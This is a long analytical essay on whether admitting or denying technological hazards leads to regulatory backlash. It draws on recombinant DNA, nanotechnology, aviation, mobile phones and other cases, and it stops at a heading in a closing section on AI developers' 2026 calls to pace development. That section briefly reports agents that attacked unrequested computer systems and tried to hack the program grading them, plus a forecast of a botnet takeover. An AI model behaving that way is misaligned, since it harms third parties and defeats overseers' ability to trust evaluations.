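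In February 1977 the city passed the ordinance that the board had recommended. It banned experiments at P4, the highest containment level, and set up a city committee to oversee the rest. Time's *Doomsday* called the standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones, but the scientists found them more of a burden than that. David Baltimore of MIT, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city forbade work that the federal rules allowed.

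The scientists' candour clearly helped cause this dispute. If Berg's group had stayed silent, few people outside biology would have known there was anything to fear, and residents could tell from the label "P3" that Harvard was planning for some danger. Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, recalls that relations with the public worsened soon after Asilomar.

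But Harvard's vague notice and decades of bad feeling between the city and its universities also contributed a lot to the local fight. These can't be the whole explanation, because residents of Ann Arbor, Madison, Princeton and other university towns debated the research too. Most likely, openness about the hazard started the argument, secrecy about the building made it angrier, and open hearings helped settle it.

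### Federal rules that loosened

Environmental Law Reporter (1977) wrote that there was nearly a consensus that some federal law would eventually control recombinant DNA research. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes proposals ranging from laboratory licences to a complete moratorium. Two bills got through committee, but neither chamber debated any of the bills on the floor.

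The work proceeded instead under NIH guidelines, which drew heavily on Asilomar. The guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, though most companies said they would comply. The table shows how the rules changed.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists ask for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment | Tighter |
| February 1975 | Asilomar agrees to resume most work under safeguards | Looser |
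| June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines | Tighter |
| February 1977 | Cambridge passes its ordinance | Tighter |
| December 1978 | NIH eases the guidelines and adds a way to revise them | Looser |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for many experiments with K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Looser |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts research with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies | Looser |
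| April 1982 | NIH simplifies the guidelines but keeps them compulsory for institutions it funds | Looser |

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the lack of a law to divisions within Congress. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to cities. Fredrickson had argued for guidelines because officials could revise them quickly. He also opened the meetings of the NIH advisory committee to the public. In 1978 he accepted, reluctantly at first, more committee members who were not biologists, and he later thought they had calmed the politics.

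Evidence of safety mattered at least as much as early admission of hazards. By 1977 specialists had concluded that E. coli K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Berg (1995) wrote that researchers had since done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The early rules were therefore stricter than the danger warranted, partly because scientists had spoken up. But the federal rules loosened as the evidence improved, whereas Europe's rules on GM crops became tighter.

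Biologists' openness about the risks of engineered bacteria in American laboratories may even have contributed to the European rules. The EU's first GM law, passed in 1990, fifteen years after Asilomar, dealt with the same technique and the same fear of escape. If the openness did contribute, it hurt seed companies most, though they had not been involved.

### Two companies, two neighbouring cities

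A closer test of how companies should talk about hazards came when biotechnology firms began looking for laboratories around Boston. Scheffler's history follows two of these firms, both co-founded by Harvard scientists and planning to use recombinant DNA.

Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980, even though one of its investors had warned about the city's biohazard committee. Residents near the site said they were frightened. The review board discovered that some local sewers were wooden, more than a century old and prone to leaking into basements, so Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. The company also accepted inspections, health checks on workers and fees to pay for them. In return, it wanted a permanent permit, because any annual review could have led to the closure of an expensive building. The council passed a revised ordinance by eight votes to one in April 1981.

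The Genetics Institute tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. It told the city that the early safety concerns were illusory and blamed them on left-wing radicals and politicians seeking headlines. Its founder, Mark Ptashne, said he was willing to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan. One alderman asked how Somerville should feel "if five years ago this was frightening to people of your background". The city refused a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so the company left.

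Ptashne was probably right about the danger, as Monsanto was about its soya, but dismissing people's fears did not get him a building. Cambridge and Somerville make a good comparison because the technology, region and year were the same. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Cambridge had spent months learning about the subject in 1976, while Somerville was hearing about it for the first time.

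Cambridge also had money to gain. The city had lost factories, and a 1980 state law had limited its property taxes. In 1982, before a vote on the Genetics Institute's next site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in Cambridge. That June, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink. Biogen's president had to answer questions from officials and take water samples from the drains, but the company opened its new plant the following year. The prospect of jobs and tax revenue may have limited the damage, as may trust in the rules.

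Feldman and Lowe's *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) argues that Cambridge's ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, unexpectedly helped keep the biotech industry there. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that banks were more willing to lend for construction when they knew which permits a factory would need ten years later. By 2024, about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the industry's trade association had become one of the groups asking for them.

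### Nanotechnology and public indifference

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Around 2000, governments were investing heavily in it and promising a new industrial revolution. Andrew Maynard, who helped coordinate American research on its risks, recalls in The Conversation that people in the field watched the reaction to GM crops and feared a similar reaction to nanotechnology. Environmental groups were already disputing claims that the technology was safe. Other critics imagined "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that would consume the planet.

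Funders therefore paid for research on health, environmental and social effects while most products were still in development. They also brought campaigners, teachers and social scientists into the discussion, and a 2003 American law made wide participation part of the national programme. Maynard and his co-author credit this work with laying the foundation for the field's later success, though Maynard did some of it, which may incline him to think it mattered.

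Regulation did follow, but most of it required companies to disclose information, unlike the moratorium on GM crops. Berkeley, California, required companies to report on their nanomaterials in 2006. Cambridge considered a similar ordinance, but its health department advised against one in 2008. The EU has required cosmetics to list nanomaterials on their labels since 2013, and the United States introduced a reporting rule in 2017.

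Public opinion was calm too, but mostly because few people were paying attention. In 2009 Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. People who expected more benefit than risk from nanotechnology outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one, and about 44 per cent were unsure. More than half of all respondents knew nothing about nanotechnology, so discussion of its hazards is unlikely to have reassured them.

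An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, published the same year, suggests that the discussion might not have reassured them anyway. Among the more than 1,800 Americans who took part, those who received no information held similar views of nanotechnology regardless of their political values. When others read a balanced account of its risks and benefits, people who favoured business and free markets became more positive, while egalitarians became more worried.

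Early discussion of nanotechnology did not win over committed opponents. The French government organised a national debate in 2009 and 2010, and protesters who considered it a sham disrupted several of the meetings. A small number of extremists elsewhere turned to violence, and in 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a Mexican university.

Nanotechnology was also lucky. In March 2006 about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The manufacturer withdrew it within days, and investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles. If it had, the incident would have tested whether the early discussion of risks protected the field from a backlash. Low public attention explains the absence of a backlash better than candour does, although candour may have influenced the few people who write rules and lead campaigns.

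### What airlines advertise and what investigators publish

Gioino uses the history of airline advertising to argue that Anthropic should talk less about danger. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp's research, American airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertising, because each might remind people of a crash. Pan Am broke this habit in the 1980s, when terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights, by telling passengers how secure it was. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the disaster convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

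Pan Am's campaign offered reassurance that events disproved, so it is weak evidence against admitting hazards. It supports the narrower point that a company shouldn't use safety as a slogan if it can't guarantee it.

Outside its advertising, the aviation industry is unusually open about its hazards. The National Transportation Safety Board, which neither runs nor regulates airlines, investigates American crashes and publishes its findings. Under international rules, the investigating country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days. American law bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which weakens one of the main reasons companies fear admitting fault.

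Pilots can also report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In 1976 the government opened a confidential reporting system for near misses. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes names and publishes the lessons.

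The law requires airlines to submit to crash investigations, so their openness about accidents isn't quite candour. Compulsory investigation may work better than voluntary candour, because passengers don't have to judge an airline's honesty if someone else examines the wreckage. Airlines can then leave the risk of crashes out of their advertisements without concealing it.

Boeing went against this system after a new 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. When investigators reported a month later that software had repeatedly pushed the nose down, Boeing replied that the model was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. A second crash in March 2019 killed another 157 people. The American regulator at first saw no reason to ground the plane, and European officials later insisted on reviewing its design themselves instead of accepting American approval. The United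 States kept the model out of service for twenty months, and Congress tightened the certification of new aircraft in 2020. The two similar crashes would have justified most of this even if Boeing had not made its statement, and the restrictions fell on one model and its maker, not on flying in general.

### Does voluntary restraint forestall law?

Companies often hope that voluntary limits will dissuade governments from regulating them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can push for environmental rules. They reached the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. They told participants about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had adopted, then measured how much government regulation they still wanted.

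Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The response of activists and officials is striking because they know more about the subject than voters do and have more influence over the law. But the experiments measured what people wanted, which legislatures may not enact. Malhotra and colleagues also regard the effect as an overlooked source of corporate power, since a promise that costs companies little can displace a rule that would have done more good.

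In other experiments, however, announcements that companies had voluntarily changed their practices increased support for legislation among some people, depending on their politics, perhaps because the news convinced them that there was a problem. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* concludes from theory alone that self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also causes delay.

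Recombinant DNA fits the idea that full participation matters fairly well. Nearly all researchers followed the NIH guidelines, and Congress dropped the matter. Nanotechnology fits too. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to volunteer safety data on their nanomaterials. About thirty did so in the first year, and the agency estimated that their submissions left out roughly nine-tenths of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. A 2017 rule filled that gap by making reporting compulsory.

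In Boston, a promise of self-regulation failed to satisfy critics. After leaving Somerville, the Genetics Institute arranged to rent space from a hospital near Mission Hill, a working-class district that had spent years fighting nearby medical institutions over a diesel power station. The hospital promised to make the company follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of its lease. Hundreds of residents came to the hearings, some complaining about "venture capital bandits". They wanted the city to monitor laboratory sewers and to keep companies out until they complied. Researchers lobbied hard against this, and Boston eventually passed rules close to those in Cambridge. A Cambridge councillor, Sandra Graham, had also objected to self-regulation when her city extended its rules to companies in 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes her: "you cannot leave it up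 to private industry to regulate themselves".

Mission Hill residents doubted that anyone would enforce the federal safeguards against a private company, and the NIH had no power to do so. They did not complain that the safeguards were too weak as written. A voluntary promise does little to reassure people who already distrust whoever makes it, much as reassuring news does little to help an unpopular industry.

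### Would these fields have done well anyway?

The fields that spoke openly about hazards may differ from the others in ways that matter more than candour. The hazards feared from recombinant DNA never materialised. Asbestos was killing people, so its makers could not have hoped for the same result by telling the truth in 1933. Admitting the danger then would have saved many lives, but it would probably have brought regulation sooner.

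The biologists also had little to lose by being candid. In 1974 nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, so a pause delayed their research by some months but lost them no customers. DuPont, similarly, could afford to give up CFCs. If companies admit hazards mainly when they can afford to, candid industries will tend to fare well even if candour doesn't help them.

The industries also differ in size and visibility. Nanotechnology is a set of methods used in many industries, so people have no single company to blame. An airline can't hide a crash, so it gains little by denying one, and its crew share the danger with the passengers. With cigarettes, nobody could prove for decades what had killed a particular smoker.

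Comparisons within one industry remove some of these differences, so the contrast between Biogen and the Genetics Institute is more informative than its size suggests. But neither company's bacteria made anybody ill. At Asilomar, a law professor named Roger Dworkin warned the scientists that they could be liable for harm. If an organism had escaped from one of their laboratories and started an epidemic, the 1974 letter would have proved that they knew of the danger, and a jury might have read it much as later juries read the tobacco companies' memos.

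## Which explains restriction best: denial, harm, accidents or distrust of regulators?

Evidence of harm best predicts whether governments eventually restrict a technology. How soon and how strictly they do so depends a good deal on accidents and on what users would lose. Denial is a poor predictor, because firms or regulators denied the hazard in most of the fourteen cases in the table, including several that met no backlash. "Partly" in the restriction column means that some of the response, or the response in some places, went beyond the evidence of harm. Other people could reasonably fill in several cells differently.

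| Case | Did firms deny the hazard? | Did regulators or officials? | Evidence of harm | Focusing event | Benefit that users could see | Restriction (backlash?) | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops, Europe | Yes | Yes, mainly over beef | Weak | Unlabelled soya, 1996 | Low | Moratorium, then strict approvals (yes) | Large, partly reversed |
| GM crops, US | Yes | Yes | Weak | StarLink recall, 2000 | Low for shoppers, high for farmers | Disclosure law (no) | Many doubted the food |
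| Nuclear power, US | Partly | Yes | Few deaths, small chance of catastrophe | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Moderate | Tighter rules, some state bans (partly) | Large |
| Nuclear power, France | State-owned utility | Yes | As in the US | Chernobyl, 1986 | High | Openness law (no) | Lasting scandal |
| Nuclear power, Japan | Yes | Yes | Mass evacuation | Fukushima, 2011 | High | All reactors shut for a time (partly) | Large |
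| Cigarettes, US | Yes | No | Overwhelming | Leaked papers, 1994 | High for smokers | Late limits, settlement (partly) | Large |
| Fossil fuels, US | Yes | At times | Strong | None | High | Weak limits, some withdrawn (no) | Split by party |
| CFCs | Yes | No | Strong from 1985 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Low once substitutes existed | Phase-out (no) | Small |
| Asbestos, US | Mostly concealed it | No | Overwhelming | None | Low once substitutes existed | Bankruptcies, late ban (partly) | Large among jurors |
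| Social media | Yes | No | Disputed | Leak, 2021 | High for users, low for parents | Age limits, settlement (partly) | Large |
| Recombinant DNA, US | No | No | None found | None | Low at first | Guidelines, city rules (partly) | Small |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly no | No | Uncertain | Magic Nano, 2006 | Low | Reporting and labels (no) | Hardly any |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes, briefly | Strong | Crashes, 2018 and 2019 | High | Grounded for 20 months (no) | Large among foreign regulators |
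| Mobile phones | Yes | Yes | Weak | Television claim, 1993 | Very high | Exposure limits (no) | Small |

### Is denial necessary or sufficient?

Asbestos is best left out of the count because its makers mainly concealed the hazard rather than denying it. In 11 of the other 13 cases, firms or officials denied the risk. At least some backlash followed in five of those 11, so denial clearly doesn't always provoke it. Denial doesn't look necessary either, since biologists themselves warned about recombinant DNA and still faced rules stricter than the danger warranted.

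That second answer depends on a single disputed case. Nobody knew in 1976 that the engineered bacteria were harmless, so the early guidelines and the Cambridge ordinance could fairly count as precaution rather than backlash. If we recode them that way, denial came before every remaining backlash and looks necessary. Before the recoding, backlash followed 45 per cent of denials (five of 11) and 50 per cent of the cases without denial (one of two), so denial appeared to make no difference. After the recoding, the second rate falls to zero and the first is unchanged.

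Another case, solar geoengineering, suggests that denial isn't necessary for backlash. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says that climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research into it. No company was selling anything, no accident had occurred and the risks were openly discussed. Korzekwa's project looked for technologies that people had held back, which would bias an estimate of how often denial leads to backlash, but one clear backlash without denial is enough to show that denial isn't necessary. It's less certain that this case counts as backlash, because stopping the experiments may have been careful rather than excessive.

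### Mobile phones

The usual lists of backlashes leave out mobile phones, which governments restricted little although companies and officials offered plenty of reassurance. In 1993 David Reynard said on the American television programme *Larry King Live* that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal cancer. Reason's *Fear of Phoning* (1993) mocked his reasoning but described the havoc his claim caused. Tom Wheeler, who ran the industry's American trade body, announced a research programme. Before the research began, he told reporters that phones were already safe and that it would "re-validate the findings of the existing studies", according to The Nation's *How Big Wireless Made Us Think That Cell Phones Are Safe*.

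Most of the evidence since then has supported him. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed phone radiation as "possibly carcinogenic", based mainly on six studies of people, according to *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a 2024 review by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, covered 63 papers. It concluded with "moderate" certainty that phone use does not increase the risk of brain cancer, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Exposure to radiofrequency fields from mobile phone use* (2024). Pappas, in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, cites a 2024 study of more than 250,000 people that also found no increase.

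Some scientists disagree. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* argues that these reviews give no assurance of safety, and points to effects on male fertility and pregnancy. A 2018 US government study also found signs of cancer in rodents. These findings justify further study of long-term effects, but in Australia, for example, brain cancer has not become more common despite twenty years of rapid growth in wireless use.

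The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set American exposure limits in 1996 to stop radio waves from heating the body, and decided in 2019 to keep them. In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reasoning on cancer but not on other illnesses. The FCC had relied on statements from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the evidence showed no harm, but the court found that the FDA had stated this conclusion without giving reasons. The ruling left the limits in place. European countries have similar limits and a few extra precautions. France bans advertising that promotes phones to children under 14, and Belgium bans the sale of phones designed for children under seven.

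The spread of mobile phones in Europe weakens the case that denial or distrust caused the GM moratorium. The same public had lived through the beef scandal and had heard that phones, like GM food, might pose an invisible hazard, one that was probably harmless but uncertain in the long run. Yet mobile subscriptions in the EU rose from about one for every ten people in 1996 to more than one for every two by the end of 2000, while GM food was losing support. People could see what a phone did for them and could choose whether to buy one. Phone masts, which nobody chooses individually, drew far more local opposition.

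British officials were also franker about phones than they had been about beef. In 2000 an expert group under the biologist William Stewart reported no proof of harm, but advised against letting children make non-essential calls. This candour may have helped phones spread freely in Britain, but it can't explain why they spread just as freely in the United States, where official reassurance was blander.

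American policy may yet change. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., one of the lawyers on the briefs against the FCC, now heads the federal health department. In January 2026 KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026) reported that the FDA had removed web pages saying phones were not dangerous. In September the department asked the public for evidence of health effects, including stories from people who believe wireless devices harmed them (HHS, 2026). If restrictions follow, the main cause will be who runs the department, since the science has become more reassuring.

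### Accidents, and what people would miss

The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared American politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He called an event "potentially" focusing if it was sudden, rare and harmful, and if the public and officials learned of it at about the same time. This definition does not depend on whether a law followed, so it can be used to test whether such events lead to laws without assuming the answer.

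Birkland found that such events can push a problem up the agenda, but that the result depends on the kind of event and on whether organised groups are ready to use it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade in Congress over who should pay for spills. Bills already existed, and a law followed in 1990. Reynard's television appearance reached a huge audience, but no comparable coalition was ready with a bill to restrict phones. Slow hazards such as asbestos and climate change rarely produce an event that fits the definition, which helps explain why restrictions came so late.

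Opponents of a technology may also cite a famous accident because it is persuasive, even if something else first turned them against the technology. Korzekwa notes that critics still invoke Fukushima, and admits that he can't tell how much the accident caused opposition and how much critics just use it as an argument.

Publicity is also a poor guide to danger. Allan Mazur studied 31 health alarms that caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971, and judged 18 valid and 13 false. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found that the volume of news coverage was unrelated to whether an alarm was true. Governments that respond to coverage will therefore sometimes restrict harmless things, even if no company has denied a risk.

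Whether a product is restricted can depend more on what its users would lose than on the evidence of harm. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the artificial sweetener saccharin because of rat studies like those that had ended the sale of cyclamate. By then saccharin was the only sugar substitute left on the American market, and its users protested so loudly that Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* generalises from such cases that bans depended on a product's place in daily life, not on the size of its risk. The group campaigns against health scares and chose its examples accordingly, but fossil fuels and mobile phones fit the idea well. Social media fits only if we count what voters would lose, because the teenagers who would miss it most can't vote.

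### Did distrust of regulators make Europe cautious?

David Vogel's explanation of the GM dispute is part of a general theory. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his book for The Regulatory Review, he writes that American rules on health, safety and the environment tended to be stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and the pattern then changed. If distrust of regulators after the food scandals caused that change, as he argues, official denial over beef could have led to stricter rules on many other products.

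Vogel picked prominent disputes. To avoid this, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) sampled risks at random in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They condensed the relevant entries from 403 published lists into 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers couldn't tell.

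The average over the whole period was close to zero. For 33 risks the two sides were equally strict throughout, and for another 20 the same side was always stricter (Europe for 11, the United States for nine). Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14, while the remaining 12 followed no simple pattern. Between the first five years and the last five, the average moved towards Europe by 0.06 or 0.12, depending on whether the researchers gave more weight to the scores they were surer of. A risk that switches completely moves by two points, from −1 to +1, so a shift of 0.06 is what we would see if

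0.06 × 100 ÷ 2 = 3

risks in a hundred had switched sides.

The scores are crude. They count a small difference in strictness the same as a large one, and unenforced laws the same as enforced ones. The researchers found no information on 12 of the risks and scored them as equal. The American team could also find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which could have exaggerated the shift towards Europe.

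*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book edited by Wiener and three others, added detailed case studies to these numbers. In a synopsis also titled *The Reality of Precaution*, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) describe the book's finding as selective precaution on both sides of the Atlantic. The United States was stricter than Europe about tobacco, fine particles in the air and mad cow disease. Although the mad cow scandal happened in Europe, American authorities restricted British beef and blood donations more tightly than European authorities did.

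Vogel replied that he was writing about important risks caused by business. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, therefore looked again at their 100 risks and found that business caused at least 80, of which only five had gone from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. They add that tobacco and air pollution, probably the deadliest risks in either book, don't fit Vogel's pattern.

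This is strong evidence against a general European turn to caution, but weaker evidence against Vogel's explanation of particular disputes. Distrust may matter only when the public is paying attention, and a random sample contains many risks that few people think about. Deaths are a poor measure of attention, as the controversy over GM food showed. Wiener and colleagues attribute the differences to specific crises, institutions and people. Distrust after BSE could help explain Europe's restrictions on GM crops even if it didn't change how Europe regulates other risks.

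In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases where governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. Of 88 cases that various writers had called over-regulation, they accepted only four, including saccharin. About a third were real risks, and another third, including mobile phones, were still undecided at the time. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and they required high confidence that the suspected risk was absent. Their count also leaves out excessive responses to small but real risks, which would be backlash too. Still, backlash is probably rarer than the famous examples suggest.

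### Why fourteen cases are too few

None of these broader studies recorded what companies or regulators had said about each risk, so they can't measure the effect of denial. The fourteen cases in the table can't do it either. After the recoding of recombinant DNA, five of 13 cases had a backlash and neither of the two without denial did. If backlash struck at random, both of those would escape it with a probability of

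8/13 × 7/12 ≈ 36 per cent.

A gap of 45 percentage points could therefore easily be due to chance. Researchers would need roughly 90 cases with denial and 90 without to reliably detect a real difference between rates of 45 and 25 per cent. Cases without denial would be hard to find if most companies deny their hazards.

The cases aren't independent, either. Three rows concern nuclear power, and Chernobyl affected opinion in all three countries. The table has five columns of possible causes. Even if each were a yes or no, they could combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. Nearly every case is in the table because it was already well known, and adding more famous cases would not remove that bias.

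### Following the steps inside one case

Process tracing follows the causal steps within one case and checks for evidence that each happened. It can show that denial mattered in that case without needing dozens of others. Its simplest use is to rule out possible causes. For example, the dates rule out Monsanto's advertising campaign as the cause of the halt in EU approvals of GM crops.

Evidence for an explanation is most useful when it would be surprising under any other. The 1957 law that made the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advice public is an example, because members of Congress who were worried only about accidents would more likely have asked for physical safeguards such as thicker walls. A private note from a minister saying "we need a ban because nobody believes the company" would be stronger evidence still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators would find such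 a note in 20 per cent of cases where denial caused the ban and in 2 per cent of cases where it didn't. Finding one would raise the odds that denial caused the ban from even to ten to one, or about 91 per cent. Finding none would change little, since most ministers don't write such notes even when denial is the cause.

Politicians' public explanations for a restriction are less reliable, because it is more appealing to blame a dishonest company than to admit to panic. Private papers, drafts of bills and the order of events are better evidence because they are harder to falsify afterwards. Even a convincing history of one ban doesn't show how often denial leads to restriction elsewhere.

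Wiener and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using a representative sample to find patterns and detailed histories to explain them. In 2013 they were doing this with 30 risks. If researchers also recorded who had denied each risk, and when, they could test the backlash claim directly, except for hazards that companies had hidden successfully.

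## What do AI developers say about hazards, and how have the public and governments responded?

With AI, the roles in the fourteen cases above are nearly reversed. By December 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were asking for limits on their own technology, while an adviser to President Trump said that fear of AI was turning into a panic. Most Americans distrust the people giving the warnings, and Congress has passed no law in response to the warnings. Not every developer has asked for limits, and those that have do not always act in line with their statements.

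### Amodei's warnings

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, partly over disagreements about safety. In November 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI companies could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, who "knew there were dangers, and they didn't talk about them". He was describing concealment, but the cigarette companies had also denied the danger.

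Amodei's warnings became much more specific on 12 September 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and this process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people could understand the results. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work.

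Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Outsiders can't easily check this forecast. Amodei added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they could check safety work during and after training. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help because competition law forbids some such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

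Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with a pause, but only if safety research advances that quickly.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles, as listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit is the most concrete. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training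 or a release.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Some people who share his fears think his position is too timid. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an early pause and a serious attempt at an international deal.

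### Who agreed with him

Several of Amodei's competitors supported the September essay within days, in statements collected by Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

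AI executives disagreed about who should be in charge. Hassabis wanted a standards body, probably funded by the industry and modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk had suggested that competitors spend a week or two examining each other's new models, since they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to "a handful of entities" controlling it.

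OpenAI published a memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as an agreement between developers that would require safeguards before each step up in capability.

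The memo's weak point is measurement. It refers to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Models that predict better are usually more capable overall, but perplexity doesn't directly show whether a model can hack a bank or deceive its evaluators. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the memo, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on a proposal to make safeguards a condition of progress, but a limit that changes as AI improves does depend heavily on who has the power to change it.

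### The case against slowing down together

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join. He does not deny that AI could be dangerous, but he argues that each company already has good reasons to make its own models safe and can slow down whenever it needs to. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them". A company whose agents ignore instructions will lose customers, and one whose agents injure somebody will face a lawsuit. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (Business Times, 2026) reports that Meta had followed this approach itself by delaying its Muse models.

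Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, went further and said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He told reporters that market forces were enough, that "we don't need any new laws", and that a company can innovate and be safe at the same time.

They also have a legal argument. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, customers usually suffer, which is why such agreements draw scrutiny under competition law. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that plaintiffs suing four of Meta's rivals were soon making much the same argument as Zuckerberg. Amodei had conceded the difficulty when he wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support.

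How well the market argument works depends on who gets hurt. Zuckerberg is probably right about an agent that deletes its owner's files, because the customer notices at once and can switch to another company. But Hugging Face's problem was with agents that somebody else was running. Shapira and Zingales found that reputation also did little to restrain DuPont. Lawsuits are limited too, since a court can't collect more than a company owns. A developer that could cause $1 trillion of damage but has only $100 billion to lose will take too little care if it considers only its finances.

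Both men have a financial interest in their position, Huang because a slowdown could reduce demand for chips, and Zuckerberg because Meta has been trying to catch up with the leading developers. But Amodei has interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, and uses Amodei's essay to argue that governments should set the pace instead of the companies.

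### Sacks's objection

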